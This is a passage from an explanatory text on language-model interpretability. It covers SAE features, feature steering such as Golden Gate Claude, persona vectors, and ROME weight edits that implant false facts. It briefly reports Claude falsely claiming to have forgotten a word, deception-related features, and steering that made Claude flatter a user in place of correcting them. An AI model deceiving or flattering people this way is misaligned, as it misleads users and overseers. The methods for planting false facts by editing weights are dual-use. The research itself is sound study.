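The researchers had picked those four features for being easy to interpret, so they also compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons. Claude 3 Opus wrote an explanation for each and used it to predict activations on new text. Its predictions were significantly better for the features than for the neurons. Most features also did not closely match any single neuron in earlier layers. For 82% of those examined, no such neuron had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature.

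### Evidence that the features are abstract

A feature that was active only on the English words "Golden Gate Bridge" would be little more than a word detector. The one in Claude 3 Sonnet was also strongly active on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, even after the experimenters had removed any English in parentheses. It responded to pictures of the bridge too, although the SAE's training data contained no images. (Amplifying this feature changed how the model described itself, which became the best-known demonstration of steering.)

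Code allows more exact tests, because one can say precisely what is wrong with a program. One feature was active on a misspelled variable name, "rihgt" for "right", in Python, C and Scheme. It was not active on the same misspelling in walking directions written in English, so it wasn't a general typo detector. It also responded to division by zero, invalid inputs and code that asserts something provably false, such as 1 == 2. These cases have no word or symbol in common, but in each one something has gone wrong in a program.

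Another feature tracked addition. It was active on a function's name when earlier code had defined the function to add two numbers, and inactive when the code had defined it to multiply them. It was also active on a function that did no arithmetic itself but called one that added. This pattern requires the model to infer what a function does from the code.

Templeton and colleagues found some features related to deception, including ones for secrecy, sudden betrayal, and people who hide their strength while they wait for the right moment. In one test, they asked the model to forget a word, which a transformer can't do while the word is still in its prompt. The model claimed to have forgotten it. Just before this answer, a feature was active that also responds to stories about people torn between two options. The researchers say they might not have predicted this feature's involvement, and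 a probe for lies could have missed it.

The feature's activity does not show that the model felt conflicted or knew it was lying, because the same feature is active when the model reads about someone else's dilemma. Templeton and colleagues distinguish between knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying, and a feature for deception would be useful in all three.

### Larger dictionaries and repeated runs

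A dictionary would be most useful for inspection if it listed the units that the model itself uses. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) say these units would have to be unique (there is only one right list), complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit can be divided further). They argue that SAEs fall short on completeness and atomicity.

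Changing the size of the dictionary changes the features. Of three dictionaries trained on activations from Claude 3 Sonnet, the smallest had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven more specific ones. This is called feature splitting. On its own it might be harmless, since the extra features could just represent the same concept in more detail.

Leask and colleagues moved features from larger SAEs into smaller ones and measured the effect on reconstruction. Some of the features improved it, so the smaller SAE had been missing information. Others mostly repeated what was already there, and some of these resembled several of the smaller SAE's features at once and seemed to be combinations of them. In their example, a small SAE might have separate features for "blue" and "square", while a large one has a single feature for "blue square".

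Such combinations can lower the loss, as the example with x = (3, 4) shows. Reconstructing that activation from "bridges" and "San Francisco" gives a loss of 0.7. If the dictionary also has a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature with direction (0.6, 0.8), that feature alone can reconstruct x with strength 5, which gives a loss of 0.5. The loss is lower with the combined feature even if the language model never treats the combination as a unit, because the loss depends only on the activations and not on what later layers do with them.

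Leask and colleagues then trained an SAE on the directions in another SAE's dictionary and found that these often broke down further. A feature for Einstein broke down into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". This shows that the feature isn't atomic, but it is weaker evidence that the model doesn't use it as a unit. People can also break their concept of Einstein into parts, but they don't need to go through the parts each time they use it.

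More troubling, training the same SAE twice with different random seeds can produce mostly different features. The seed determines the random numbers that an SAE's weights start with. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the seed and compared the resulting dictionaries. They counted a feature as shared if it had a counterpart in the other dictionary with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder. (For directions of length 1, cosine similarity is the dot product.) With dictionaries of about 131,000 features trained on part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared. For a much smaller model, Pythia 160M, 42% were shared, and even after nine runs, about 35% of features had appeared in only one run.

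Many of the unshared features had good explanations, so a sensible label doesn't show that a feature would appear in another training run. The overlap fell as dictionaries grew, though longer training raised it. SAEs trained with the penalty on total strength agreed more from run to run than TopK SAEs did. Earlier studies of GPT-2 that used smaller dictionaries of this type had found over 90% of features in common. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE offers a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations rather than a list of the features the model truly uses.

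### Models and dictionaries filled with random numbers

If an SAE reveals what a model has learned, it should find much less in a model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers and trained SAEs on the activations of the resulting networks. A language model then wrote a label for each feature in a sample, and the researchers scored each label by how well it could be used to tell real activations from false ones.

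In many settings, especially with the larger models, the random networks scored about as well as the trained ones. This is most likely because a random network still processes real text. It gives the word "bridge" the same starting vector every time, so an SAE can find a feature that is active on "bridge", and a language model can label it correctly. When the experimenters gave each occurrence of a word a fresh random vector, scores fell to around chance.

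High scores for labels are therefore poor evidence that a feature reflects something the model has learned. But Heap and colleagues also found a difference that the scores didn't capture: features in later layers of trained models responded to a wider variety of tokens, while features in random networks responded to only one or a few tokens at any depth. Random networks don't seem to produce the kind of feature that provides the best evidence from Claude 3 Sonnet, since nothing in random weights would link the bridge's name in Greek to a photograph of it, or a misspelled variable to a division by zero.

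In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained language model but randomized parts of the SAE. In one version they fixed the dictionary's directions at random values, in another they fixed the encoder at random values, and in a third they let each direction move only a limited distance from its random starting point. They compared these restricted SAEs with normal ones on four standard tests.

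| Test | Normal SAE | SAE with random parts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of feature labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting known concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted edits to the model's output | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The differences are small enough to undermine these tests as proof that an SAE has found the right features, but they don't show that trained dictionaries are random. In the version with limited movement, a direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, so it could still turn by about 37 degrees. A direction that turned that far towards one of the model's own features could reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it, which is enough to be informative.

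Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, so they could check which features the SAEs recovered. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%, and 99.9% when all features were equally common. SAEs may do better on real models, because this test had 20 features active at a time in only 100 dimensions. Still, the 65% of variance explained in Claude 3 Sonnet doesn't by itself show that the features are the right ones.

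### Curved concepts and stable features

One explanation for the disagreements between dictionaries is that some concepts, like the days and months that form circles, don't correspond to single directions. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) examined concepts that vary continuously, such as temperature, colour and the date, in Llama 3.1 8B. The activations formed curved shapes in which nearby points had similar meanings. When the researchers gradually moved activations from the average for one value of a concept to the average for another, the model's predictions also changed smoothly, so the model seems to use these shapes.

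An SAE can only describe a curve by covering it with straight directions. To represent calendar years, most of the SAEs learned some features that responded to the final digit, and so were active every ten years. Other features carried information about the decade. No single feature represented the year. The full reconstruction preserved the curve, but someone reading the features one at a time would see only fragments of it. Bhalla and colleagues suggest this could explain why steering with a single feature often works badly, since it pushes the activation off the curve instead of along it.

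It could also explain why different runs produce different features. Suppose a concept forms a circle in two dimensions. Three directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees can reconstruct every point on the circle, using at most two of them at a time. Directions at 60, 180 and 300 degrees work equally well, so the choice between the two sets is arbitrary. Each direction in one set is at least 60 degrees from every direction in the other, which means their cosine similarity is never above 0.5. By the 0.7 standard, the two dictionaries have no features in common, even though they describe the same circle.

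Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, offer the most detailed defence of SAEs against the objection that different random seeds produce different features. They trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 and found that, on average, a feature had a counterpart in about 75% of the other runs. Most features recurred in either nearly every run or almost none.

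Removing some of the stable features, the ones that kept recurring, harmed the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing unstable ones. The experimenters removed four times as many unstable features to compensate for their being active less often. The unstable features tended to respond to surface details such as punctuation or fragments of words, and the word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their explanations, compared with 11.3% for the stable ones.

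Gerasimov and colleagues also found that although individual unstable features rarely recurred, the region of activation space they covered together did, as the example of the circle would suggest. They then pooled the features from many runs and built new SAEs from the ones that recurred most often. After a little further training, these reconstructed the activations nearly as well as ordinary SAEs, so a dictionary can be made more repeatable with little loss of reconstruction accuracy.

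This is a good reply to the claim that SAE features are arbitrary, but the test conditions were favourable. GPT-2 is small by current standards and the dictionaries had only 16,384 features, whereas Paulo and Belrose found the least agreement with a larger model and larger dictionaries. The measure of importance may also underrate rare features. A feature active on one token in a thousand has little effect on average, but it could be essential to how the model handles an unusual subject that an investigator may care about.

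Other researchers defend SAEs without claiming that there is one correct dictionary. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. This seems reasonable, since the same thing can be described accurately in more than one vocabulary. But it means that a label alone doesn't show that a feature is one of the model's own concepts. The case is much stronger if the feature also reappears across runs, responds to the concept in very different forms, and changes the model's output in the expected way when someone alters it.

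### A list of concepts is not a list of claims

Features can reveal steps a model takes to recall a fact. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet a prompt asking for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, then switched off each active feature to see which mattered most for the answer "Sacramento". The top five were features for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. The prompt doesn't mention California, Los Angeles or the Lakers, so the model must have supplied these. When the prompt asked for the team's biggest rival instead, the features for California and Los Angeles had little effect. The researchers admit the example is somewhat cherry-picked. They also had to measure effects to find the relevant features, because the Lakers feature was only the 70th most active on the prompt and the California feature the 97th.

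The list still leaves out the claims themselves, as in Chalmers's example of *kill* and *humans*. It contains Bryant and the Lakers, but not the fact that he played for them. A reader who knows some basketball fills in that fact without noticing.

A dictionary could in principle contain features for whole claims, or a feature that marks statements as true. The feature for errors in code is fairly close to the second kind, though only for code. But Templeton and colleagues estimate that a dictionary would need about a billion working features before it included one for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens, and many claims are rarer than that.

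Finding a feature for a claim also wouldn't show whether the model accepted the claim. Templeton and colleagues note that a model may use its features for emotions even when it denies having emotions.

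## Golden Gate Claude and the evidence from steering

For about 24 hours in May 2024, anyone could talk to a version of Claude 3 Sonnet that worked the Golden Gate Bridge into almost every answer. Anthropic made it by amplifying a single feature for the bridge, which it had found with a sparse autoencoder. This is an example of steering, in which researchers change a model's activations along a chosen direction while it runs and observe how the output changes. Steering can show whether a direction affects what a model writes, which a probe or a list of features can't show alone.

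### The demonstration

In the experiment behind the demonstration, Templeton and colleagues held the bridge feature at ten times the highest strength they had recorded for it in ordinary text. Claude would normally answer a question about its physical form by saying that it was an AI model and had none. Anthropic reported that, with the feature amplified, it answered, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge… my physical form is the iconic bridge itself…"

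Anthropic released the public version in the same week but did not state a strength in its announcement, so the tenfold figure applies only to the experiment. When users asked how to spend $10, the steered model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Its love story was about a car that longed to cross its beloved bridge on a foggy day. In *Golden Gate Claude*, the programmer Simon Willison describes asking it to name a pet pelican. It first suggested "Golden Gate", to suit the bird's orange colour and "beautiful suspension cables". It also gave him a recipe for chocolate-covered pretzels that included a step for wiping away any fog and an assurance that pedestrians could still use the bridge.

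Golden Gate Claude had the same weights as the ordinary model, but Anthropic changed its activations as it computed each reply. Without that change, it would have given its usual answers. Anthropic stressed that it had not prompted Claude to pretend to be a bridge or fine-tuned it on new examples.

### Clamping, with numbers

To clamp a feature is to hold its strength at a fixed value, whatever the text would normally produce. The program first runs the SAE on an activation x, which splits x into a reconstruction and an error, the part the SAE misses. It then changes one feature's strength in the reconstruction, adds the error back, and passes the result to the next layer. All the other terms cancel, so the new activation is

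x′ = x + (v − f)·d

Here f is the feature's normal strength on this token, v is the value the experimenter has chosen, and d is the feature's direction.

If a feature's direction is d = (0.6, 0.8) and the activation is x = (1.1, −0.2), the reading along d is 0.5. Clamping the feature to 5 adds 4.5·d, or (2.7, 3.6), so the new activation is (3.8, 3.4), and its reading along d is 5.

Templeton and colleagues did this at every token, including those in the user's question. The amount they added depended on how active the feature already was. Some experimenters instead add the same multiple of d at every token, which has a different effect on text already about the bridge.

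| Reading before | Clamping to 5 adds | Reading after clamping | Reading after always adding 4.5·d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5·d | 5 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 4.5·d | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | nothing | 5 | 9.5 |
| 7 | −2·d | 5 | 11.5 |

The example also suggests why too much steering ruins a model's output. The part of x at right angles to d, which carries everything else the model has computed, stays at length 1, while the whole vector grows from a length of about 1.1 to about 5.1. Most transformers rescale the vector to a standard size before each layer reads it, so the unrelated part still reaches later layers but shrinks from about 90% of the vector's length to about 20%.

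Templeton and colleagues mostly set features to between −10 and 10 times their recorded maximum activation. At around 100 times, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely. They usually had to go beyond the range found in ordinary text to get an interesting effect. They suspect this is because ordinary text activates several related features together, while they were changing only one.

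### What the amplified feature establishes

The demonstration shows that the feature helps cause the model to write about the bridge. The researchers had labelled the feature by looking at texts on which it was active. They then switched it on in conversations where it would have been inactive, and the output matched the label. There would be no reason to expect this match if the feature only correlated with mentions of the bridge.

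Other features passed similar checks. With the feature for errors in code clamped to three times its maximum, Claude responded to a correct program by making up an error message. When the feature was clamped to −5 times that maximum, Claude predicted the output that a buggy program would have given without the bug. These results partly meet the use criterion for a belief-like representation, since the later layers evidently respond to what the feature represents.

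Anthropic concluded that Claude probably uses these features itself to represent the world. That goes further than the bridge experiment alone can support. Amplifying a feature far beyond its natural range shows what it can do, but not what it normally does. Claude might complete "The Golden Gate Bridge is in" without relying on this feature at all. To find out, an experimenter would switch the feature off and see whether the answer suffers, as Templeton and colleagues did with the features behind "Sacramento". (Later experiments on Claude swap one concept for another, which is a different kind of test again.)

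Successful steering also doesn't show that an SAE is needed to find the direction. In seven cases where steering with a feature had worked, Templeton and colleagues built a second direction by averaging the activations on one or two examples with the concept and subtracting the average on one or two without it. The second direction worked about as well as the feature in two cases and failed to steer usefully in the other five, which included secrecy and errors in code. They acknowledge that this simpler method might do as well as the features or better with more examples.

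### Did Claude believe it was the bridge?

Claude may have said "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" because the amplified feature made bridge-related words more likely everywhere, and the question asked Claude to describe itself. The sentence has the form of a sincere report, but reading it as a report of belief requires a more complex explanation, in which Claude represented a proposition about itself and treated it as true while the feature was clamped.

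The other replies favour the simpler explanation. The same intervention produced a recommendation to drive across the bridge, a name for a pelican and a car in love. The model doesn't speak as the bridge in any of these, though a model that believed it was the bridge might have invited the user to "drive across me". The replies share the concept of the bridge, but not the claim to be it. This isn't conclusive, because a model with that belief could also be obsessed with the bridge, and people who hold strange beliefs about themselves don't mention them in every sentence.

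A controlled comparison could test whether clamping the feature makes Claude take itself to be the bridge or only makes it bring up the bridge in whatever it writes. With the feature clamped, an investigator would ask questions that don't mention the bridge but whose answers depend on what Claude is, such as "Are you heavier than a truck?" or "Do birds ever land on you?" Each would be paired with the same question about chatbots, such as "Is a chatbot heavier than a truck?" In the first case, Claude's answers about itself should change while its answers about chatbots stay the same. In the second, both sets of answers should be affected to about the same degree.

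The investigator could also keep the concept fixed and vary the claim, asking Claude to judge "You are the Golden Gate Bridge", "The Eiffel Tower is the Golden Gate Bridge" and "The Golden Gate Bridge is in Oakland". If steering only forces the concept on Claude, Claude might become more likely to accept all three, but if steering gives Claude a false belief about itself, Claude should accept only the first.

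The best measure would be the probability of "yes" or "no" as the first word of the reply. In a longer reply, the model's earlier words influence its later ones. Once "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" is in the transcript, the model is more likely to keep making the same claim, because the text it learned from is usually consistent. A long, coherent conversation in which the model claims to be the bridge is therefore weaker evidence of belief than it seems.

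Steering can change a truth probe's score directly, whatever the sentence says. Suppose the probe's direction has a dot product of 0.1 with the feature's direction d. Clamping the feature from 0.5 to 5 then raises the probe's score by 0.45 at any token. The investigator would therefore need to check that the score for "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" rises by more than the score for unrelated false sentences.

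Even if Claude clearly passed these tests, that would show at most an occurrent belief, because steering did not change the weights, which would hold a standing belief. Passing also wouldn't rule out that Claude was playing a character who believed it was a bridge, since an actor in that role would also give the right answers about trucks and birds.

In an experiment on code, Templeton and colleagues came closer to changing a specific claim. They showed Claude a function called "foo" that multiplies two numbers and asked what it returns for 1 and 2. Claude normally answered 2. When they clamped the feature for addition to five times its maximum, Claude answered 3 and explained that the function returns the sum of its inputs. They say the model was "tricked" into believing it had been asked to add.

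Here the answer and the explanation both fit one false proposition about a particular function, which is more than the bridge experiment showed. But Claude gave the number first, so it could have fitted the explanation to the answer, and the feature for addition was still clamped while it wrote the explanation. A better test would define two functions that multiply, "foo" and "bar", and clamp the feature only at the tokens that define "foo". If Claude then said that foo(2, 3) is 5 and bar(2, 3) is 6, the intervention would have changed what it took to be true of "foo", rather than just making it inclined to add. The Othello experiment did this kind of test by changing the colour of a single disc.

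### Side effects in the bias study

Golden Gate Claude's striking examples can't show how reliable steering is. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (October 2024) measured the effects of steering with 29 features related to social bias and political views, also in Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers varied the steering strength from −20 to 20 and gave the model two tests of general knowledge and multiple-choice questions designed to reveal bias.

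Steering between −5 and 5 did relatively little harm to the model's general knowledge, but accuracy fell sharply outside that range. The same limits held for all 29 features, which surprised the researchers. If their units are multiples of a feature's maximum activation, as in the earlier paper, the experiment in which Claude claimed to be a bridge was well outside the usable range.

Within the range, many features did roughly what their labels suggested. Moving a feature for anti-abortion views from one end to the other increased the model's choice of anti-abortion answers by 50%, and a feature for left-wing ideology reduced it by 47%. But there were also what the researchers call off-target effects:

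- The anti-abortion feature increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature that was actually about immigration increased them by only 3.9%.
- A feature active on discussions of gender bias increased the measured gender bias by 10% and age bias by 13%.

The gender result is a reason not to infer a feature's effect from its label. A feature that responds to discussions of bias might make a model either more careful about bias or more biased. Anthropic points out that it chose the features by the contexts in which they were active, and that those contexts may not match the features' effects.

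Steering may have changed the model's answers on immigration by changing the character who was answering, rather than one opinion. People who write against abortion are more likely than average to write against immigration too, so moving the model towards that kind of author would change both sets of answers together. Anthropic suggests only that there may be underlying correlations between the concepts.

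The measurements were noisy because the researchers sampled only ten answers to each question. They also steered the model while it processed the question, which may have changed some answers by changing how it interpreted the question. Still, a feature for considering multiple perspectives lowered the bias score for age by 17% and for disability by 7% without reducing accuracy on the bias questions. Anthropic concluded that feature steering might not yet be a reliable way to make targeted changes. In its preliminary tests, prompts had comparably precise effects.

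### Steering against prompting

In January 2025, Wu, Arora and colleagues released a larger comparison, *AxBench*, which tested about a dozen methods on two open models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using 500 concepts. They gave each model everyday instructions and tried to get one of the concepts into its replies. Another language model rated every reply from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, whether it followed the instruction and whether it was fluent.

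The overall score was the harmonic mean of these ratings, so a reply rated 1, 2 and 2 scores 3/(1 + ½ + ½) = 1.5. If any rating is zero, the overall score is zero, so a steered model that talks fluently about the bridge but ignores the user's question scores zero.

Wu and colleagues also measured how well most of the methods could detect a concept in a text. The table gives averages for both tasks.

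| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Direction trained for both tasks (ReFT-r1) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

SAE features scored 0.165 on average. Since the lowest score above zero is 1, at most about one reply in six was acceptable on all three ratings, compared with at least 45% of replies for prompting.

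The probe's results matter most for the question of belief, because it was among the best methods for detecting a concept but one of the worst for steering. As a simplified example of how this can happen, suppose a concept adds (1, 1) to the activation and an unrelated topic adds (0, 1). The best way to detect the concept is to read only the first number, which the unrelated topic doesn't affect, so a good probe learns the direction (1, 0). But adding (1, 0) to an activation produces only half of the model's pattern for the concept. The right direction to add is (1, 1), which is the difference between the average activations for texts with and without the concept, provided the unrelated topic is equally common in both sets.

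If steering with a truth probe's direction fails, that doesn't show that the model ignores whether statements are true. The probe may have found a direction that works well for detecting this information but poorly for changing it. Likewise, a direction that steers well may not be the best one for detecting what the model represents.

### The Eiffel Tower and better-chosen features

AxBench's results are hard to reconcile with Golden Gate Claude, which stayed fluent enough for a public demonstration that lasted a day. An attempt to repeat the demonstration on an open model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, shows some of the difficulties. It used an Eiffel Tower feature from a layer near the middle of the model. At a steering strength of 8, the model answered "Who are you?" by claiming to be a large metal structure, but its ideas for starting a business showed no obvious sign of the tower. At 11, the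 tower appeared in the business ideas, but the answer to "Who are you?" became repetitive gibberish.

The best strength overall was about twice the feature's recorded maximum, far below the ten times that had worked on Claude 3 Sonnet. At that strength, the steered model scored 0.44 on the AxBench scale across 400 instructions. The same model with a system prompt telling it to mention the Eiffel Tower in every reply scored 1.67. Clamping worked better than adding a fixed amount, although Wu and colleagues had found the opposite on the Gemma models. Steering with eight Eiffel Tower features at once was hardly better than steering with one.

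In some replies, a claim was followed immediately by its retraction, along the lines of "I'm the Eiffel Tower. No, actually I'm not." If the intervention had replaced the model's belief about what it is, such a correction would be odd while the feature was still amplified. It seems more likely that the usual information about the speaker was still present and sometimes determined the output. But a model could also learn this pattern from text in which people correct themselves, so the retractions are only weak evidence.

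Bad labels may partly explain why SAEs did poorly in AxBench. Wu and colleagues used labels from an automated system that tends to describe individual words and miss more abstract concepts, and they acknowledge that this probably lowered the scores. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tested this explanation by labelling features differently. They took posts from question-and-answer websites, where users tag each post with topics such as "baseball", and looked for features whose activity matched the tags.

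Steering Gemma 2 9B with the best matches came close to the AxBench score for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small number of added weights. Prompting still scored higher overall, but most of the gap disappeared when replies were scored only on how well the topic came through. The researchers had expected to need a filter to select features with a strong effect on the output, but removing it made little difference. Features chosen mainly for when they were active also tended to have the matching effect. This is more encouraging than Anthropic's bias study, though it covers only the 50 best matches on each website, and a topic such as baseball is an easier target than a social attitude.

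Prompting therefore remains the strongest method for controlling a model. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" and see its main value in research, where it can confirm that a feature's label is right. A low score for control is only weak evidence against a feature as a representation, because prompting and steering work differently. A prompt draws on everything the model has learned about following instructions, while steering pushes the model's activations along one direction without adjusting the rest of the model to match.

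### Character traits and sincerity

Steering can also target the character a chatbot presents. In 2025, Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions for traits such as malice, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. Given a description of a trait, their system writes prompts that encourage or discourage it. It then subtracts the average activation over replies without the trait from the average over replies that show it. Adding the resulting direction to the activations of two small open models brought out the trait. Shifts along these directions during fine-tuning were also closely related to changes in the models' behaviour afterwards, so the researchers used them for monitoring.

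Beliefs are also hard to read from steered answers because steering may change either how a model represents the facts or how readily it tells the truth. In an example Anthropic gives from Claude 3 Sonnet, a user claims to have invented the phrase "Stop and smell the roses". Claude normally corrected the user, but with a feature for sycophantic praise turned up, it flattered them instead. The feature does not concern the phrase's origin, so Claude probably still had the correct information but became less likely to use it. An investigator could test this by keeping the feature turned up and asking where the phrase comes from in a setting where Claude has nobody to please.

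### Steering along a curve

All of these methods push an activation in a straight line, which works poorly for concepts whose values lie on a curve. Suppose a concept's values lie on a circle of radius 1, with one value at (1, 0) and another a third of the way round at (−0.5, 0.87). The midpoint of the straight line between them is (0.25, 0.43), which is only 0.5 from the circle's centre and doesn't correspond to any value of the concept. The midpoint of the arc between them is (0.5, 0.87), which is on the circle and so does correspond to a value.

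Bhalla and colleagues suggested that this could be why steering with a single feature often works badly. *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, by Wurgaft and colleagues, takes up the idea (a manifold is a curve or surface of this kind). Goodfire, an interpretability company, published it in May 2026. Researchers must find the curve before they can steer along it, and the approach suits concepts with a natural order, which the Golden Gate Bridge doesn't obviously have.

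Steering a model's representation of a date could test its beliefs better than amplifying a concept. The Golden Gate Bridge opened in 1937. An investigator might move the model's representation of that year to 1957, along the curve the model uses to represent years, and then ask whether the bridge was open during the Second World War. The activation would stay within the range the model normally uses, and the correct answer given the altered date would be "no", which follows from the date without repeating it.

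## Editing weights and training in false facts

Steering affects a model's output only while it is applied, so a lasting change to what a model says about the Golden Gate Bridge requires changing the weights. If the fact that the bridge is in San Francisco is stored in a specific place in the weights, an engineer should be able to find it and replace "San Francisco" with "Oakland" without changing anything else. Researchers have tried such edits, and they have also trained models on documents that assert a false fact. The results are some of the most direct evidence about how weights could hold a standing belief.

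### Feed-forward layers as key-value memories

Feed-forward layers contain about two-thirds of a typical transformer's parameters, so they are a natural place to look for facts. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) proposed reading each neuron as a key paired with a value. In the formula W₂·ReLU(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, a neuron's key is its row in W₁ and its value is its column in W₂. When the incoming vector h matches the key, the layer adds the value to the residual stream, scaled by the strength of the match. A neuron whose key matched "Golden Gate Bridge" and whose value favoured "San Francisco" would be a lot like a database row.

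To see what the keys match, Geva and colleagues sampled 160 of them from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. They found the 25 training passages that best matched each key and asked graduate students to look for patterns, and the students found at least one for every key. One key in the first layer matched text ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer matched text about television shows. In the upper layers, the value's top-ranked token was the next token in the key's best-matching passage for up to 3.5% of neurons, compared with 0.0004% expected by chance.

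These patterns are mostly contexts, such as text about television shows, rather than claims about a particular show. The layer also rarely relies on a single neuron. A typical passage activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases, the layer's top token was not the top token of any single neuron. The key-value view has lasted, and *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) rates these memories nearly as interpretable as SAE features.

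### Tracing a fact through the model

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues started from facts instead of neurons. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of".

1. The model reads the prompt normally, and the experimenters save all its activations.
2. They add random noise to the starting vectors for "Space Needle" and run the model again. In an example that Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) give in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, this lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001.
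3. They repeat the noisy run but put back a saved activation at one token and layer. The more the probability of "Seattle" recovers, the more that activation matters.

The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Restoring the layer 15 vector at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 points. Restoring feed-forward outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, but restoring attention outputs there recovered only 1.6.

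Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the model recall facts about a subject when the model reaches the end of the subject's name, and that attention later carries those facts to the end of the prompt. This fits the two-step account of how a model completes the sentence about the Golden Gate Bridge. But tracing usually restores several neighbouring layers together, so it identifies a region rather than a single matrix.

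### Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome

To test their conclusion, Meng and colleagues developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which rewrites one fact by changing the matrix W₂ in a single feed-forward layer. ROME treats the whole matrix as a memory. A key is now the pattern of activity across all the layer's neurons, and W₂ turns it into a value. Moving the Eiffel Tower takes three steps:

1. **Find the key.** The program records the neurons' activity at the last token of "Eiffel Tower" after 50 short random openings, and averages it. This gives k*.
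2. **Find the value.** It searches for an output vector v* that makes the model complete the sentence with "Rome". The search also penalises changes to how the model continues "Eiffel Tower is a", so that the tower remains a tower.
3. **Write the pair into the matrix**, using the formula

W₂′ = W₂ + Λ·(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − W₂k*) / ((C⁻¹k*)·k*)

C is a matrix that summarises the keys the layer normally produces, estimated from Wikipedia text. The edit adds a single column multiplied by a single row, which makes it "rank-one". For any key k, the edit changes the layer's output by Λ multiplied by the number (C⁻¹k*)·k, so that number determines how much the edit changes the output for keys other than k*.

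Suppose each key and value has only two numbers. The key for the Eiffel Tower is (1, 0) and the key for the Louvre is (0.6, 0.8). The value (1, 0) stands for Paris and (0, 1) for Rome. If W₂ has the rows (1, 0.5) and (0, 0), it maps both keys to the value for Paris. The table compares ROME with a simpler edit that leaves out C.

| Matrix | Output for the Eiffel Tower | Output for the Louvre |
|---|---|---|
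| Before the edit | (1, 0), Paris | (1, 0), Paris |
| Edited without C | (0, 1), Rome | (0.4, 0.6), more Rome than Paris |
| Edited with C | (0, 1), Rome | (1, 0), Paris |

The simple edit also changes the layer's output for the Louvre because the two keys overlap. With C, the row that ROME adds comes from C⁻¹k* = (1, −0.75), whose dot product with the Louvre's key is zero, so the Louvre's output stays the same. A real layer handles far more subjects than it has dimensions, so the correction can reduce such side effects but not remove them all.

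On their project page, Meng and colleagues describe making this edit to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. Given a prompt about travelling to the tower from Berlin, the edited model treated the tower as being in Rome, and when asked about nearby sights it suggested places in Rome. They distinguish knowing a fact from saying it. Knowledge should hold when the wording changes, and editing it shouldn't make the model place every other tourist attraction in Rome.

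The team tested both requirements on 7,500 false facts in GPT-2 XL. After ROME's edits, the new answer was more likely than the old one in nearly every case, and in 96.4% of paraphrases. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, the true answer was still more likely in 75.4% of cases, close to the 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer also implanted the facts, but the true answer for similar subjects was then more likely in only 40.4% of cases.

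### Edits that work in the wrong place

Hase and colleagues tested whether facts are stored where tracing finds them, as ROME's success had seemed to confirm. They checked 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly, one by one. Tracing placed many of them outside layers 4 to 9, the layers that ROME and its successor MEMIT edit.

Tracing results barely predicted where edits would succeed, although an edit should work best at the layer where tracing locates a fact if the fact is stored there. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between the tracing result and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%.

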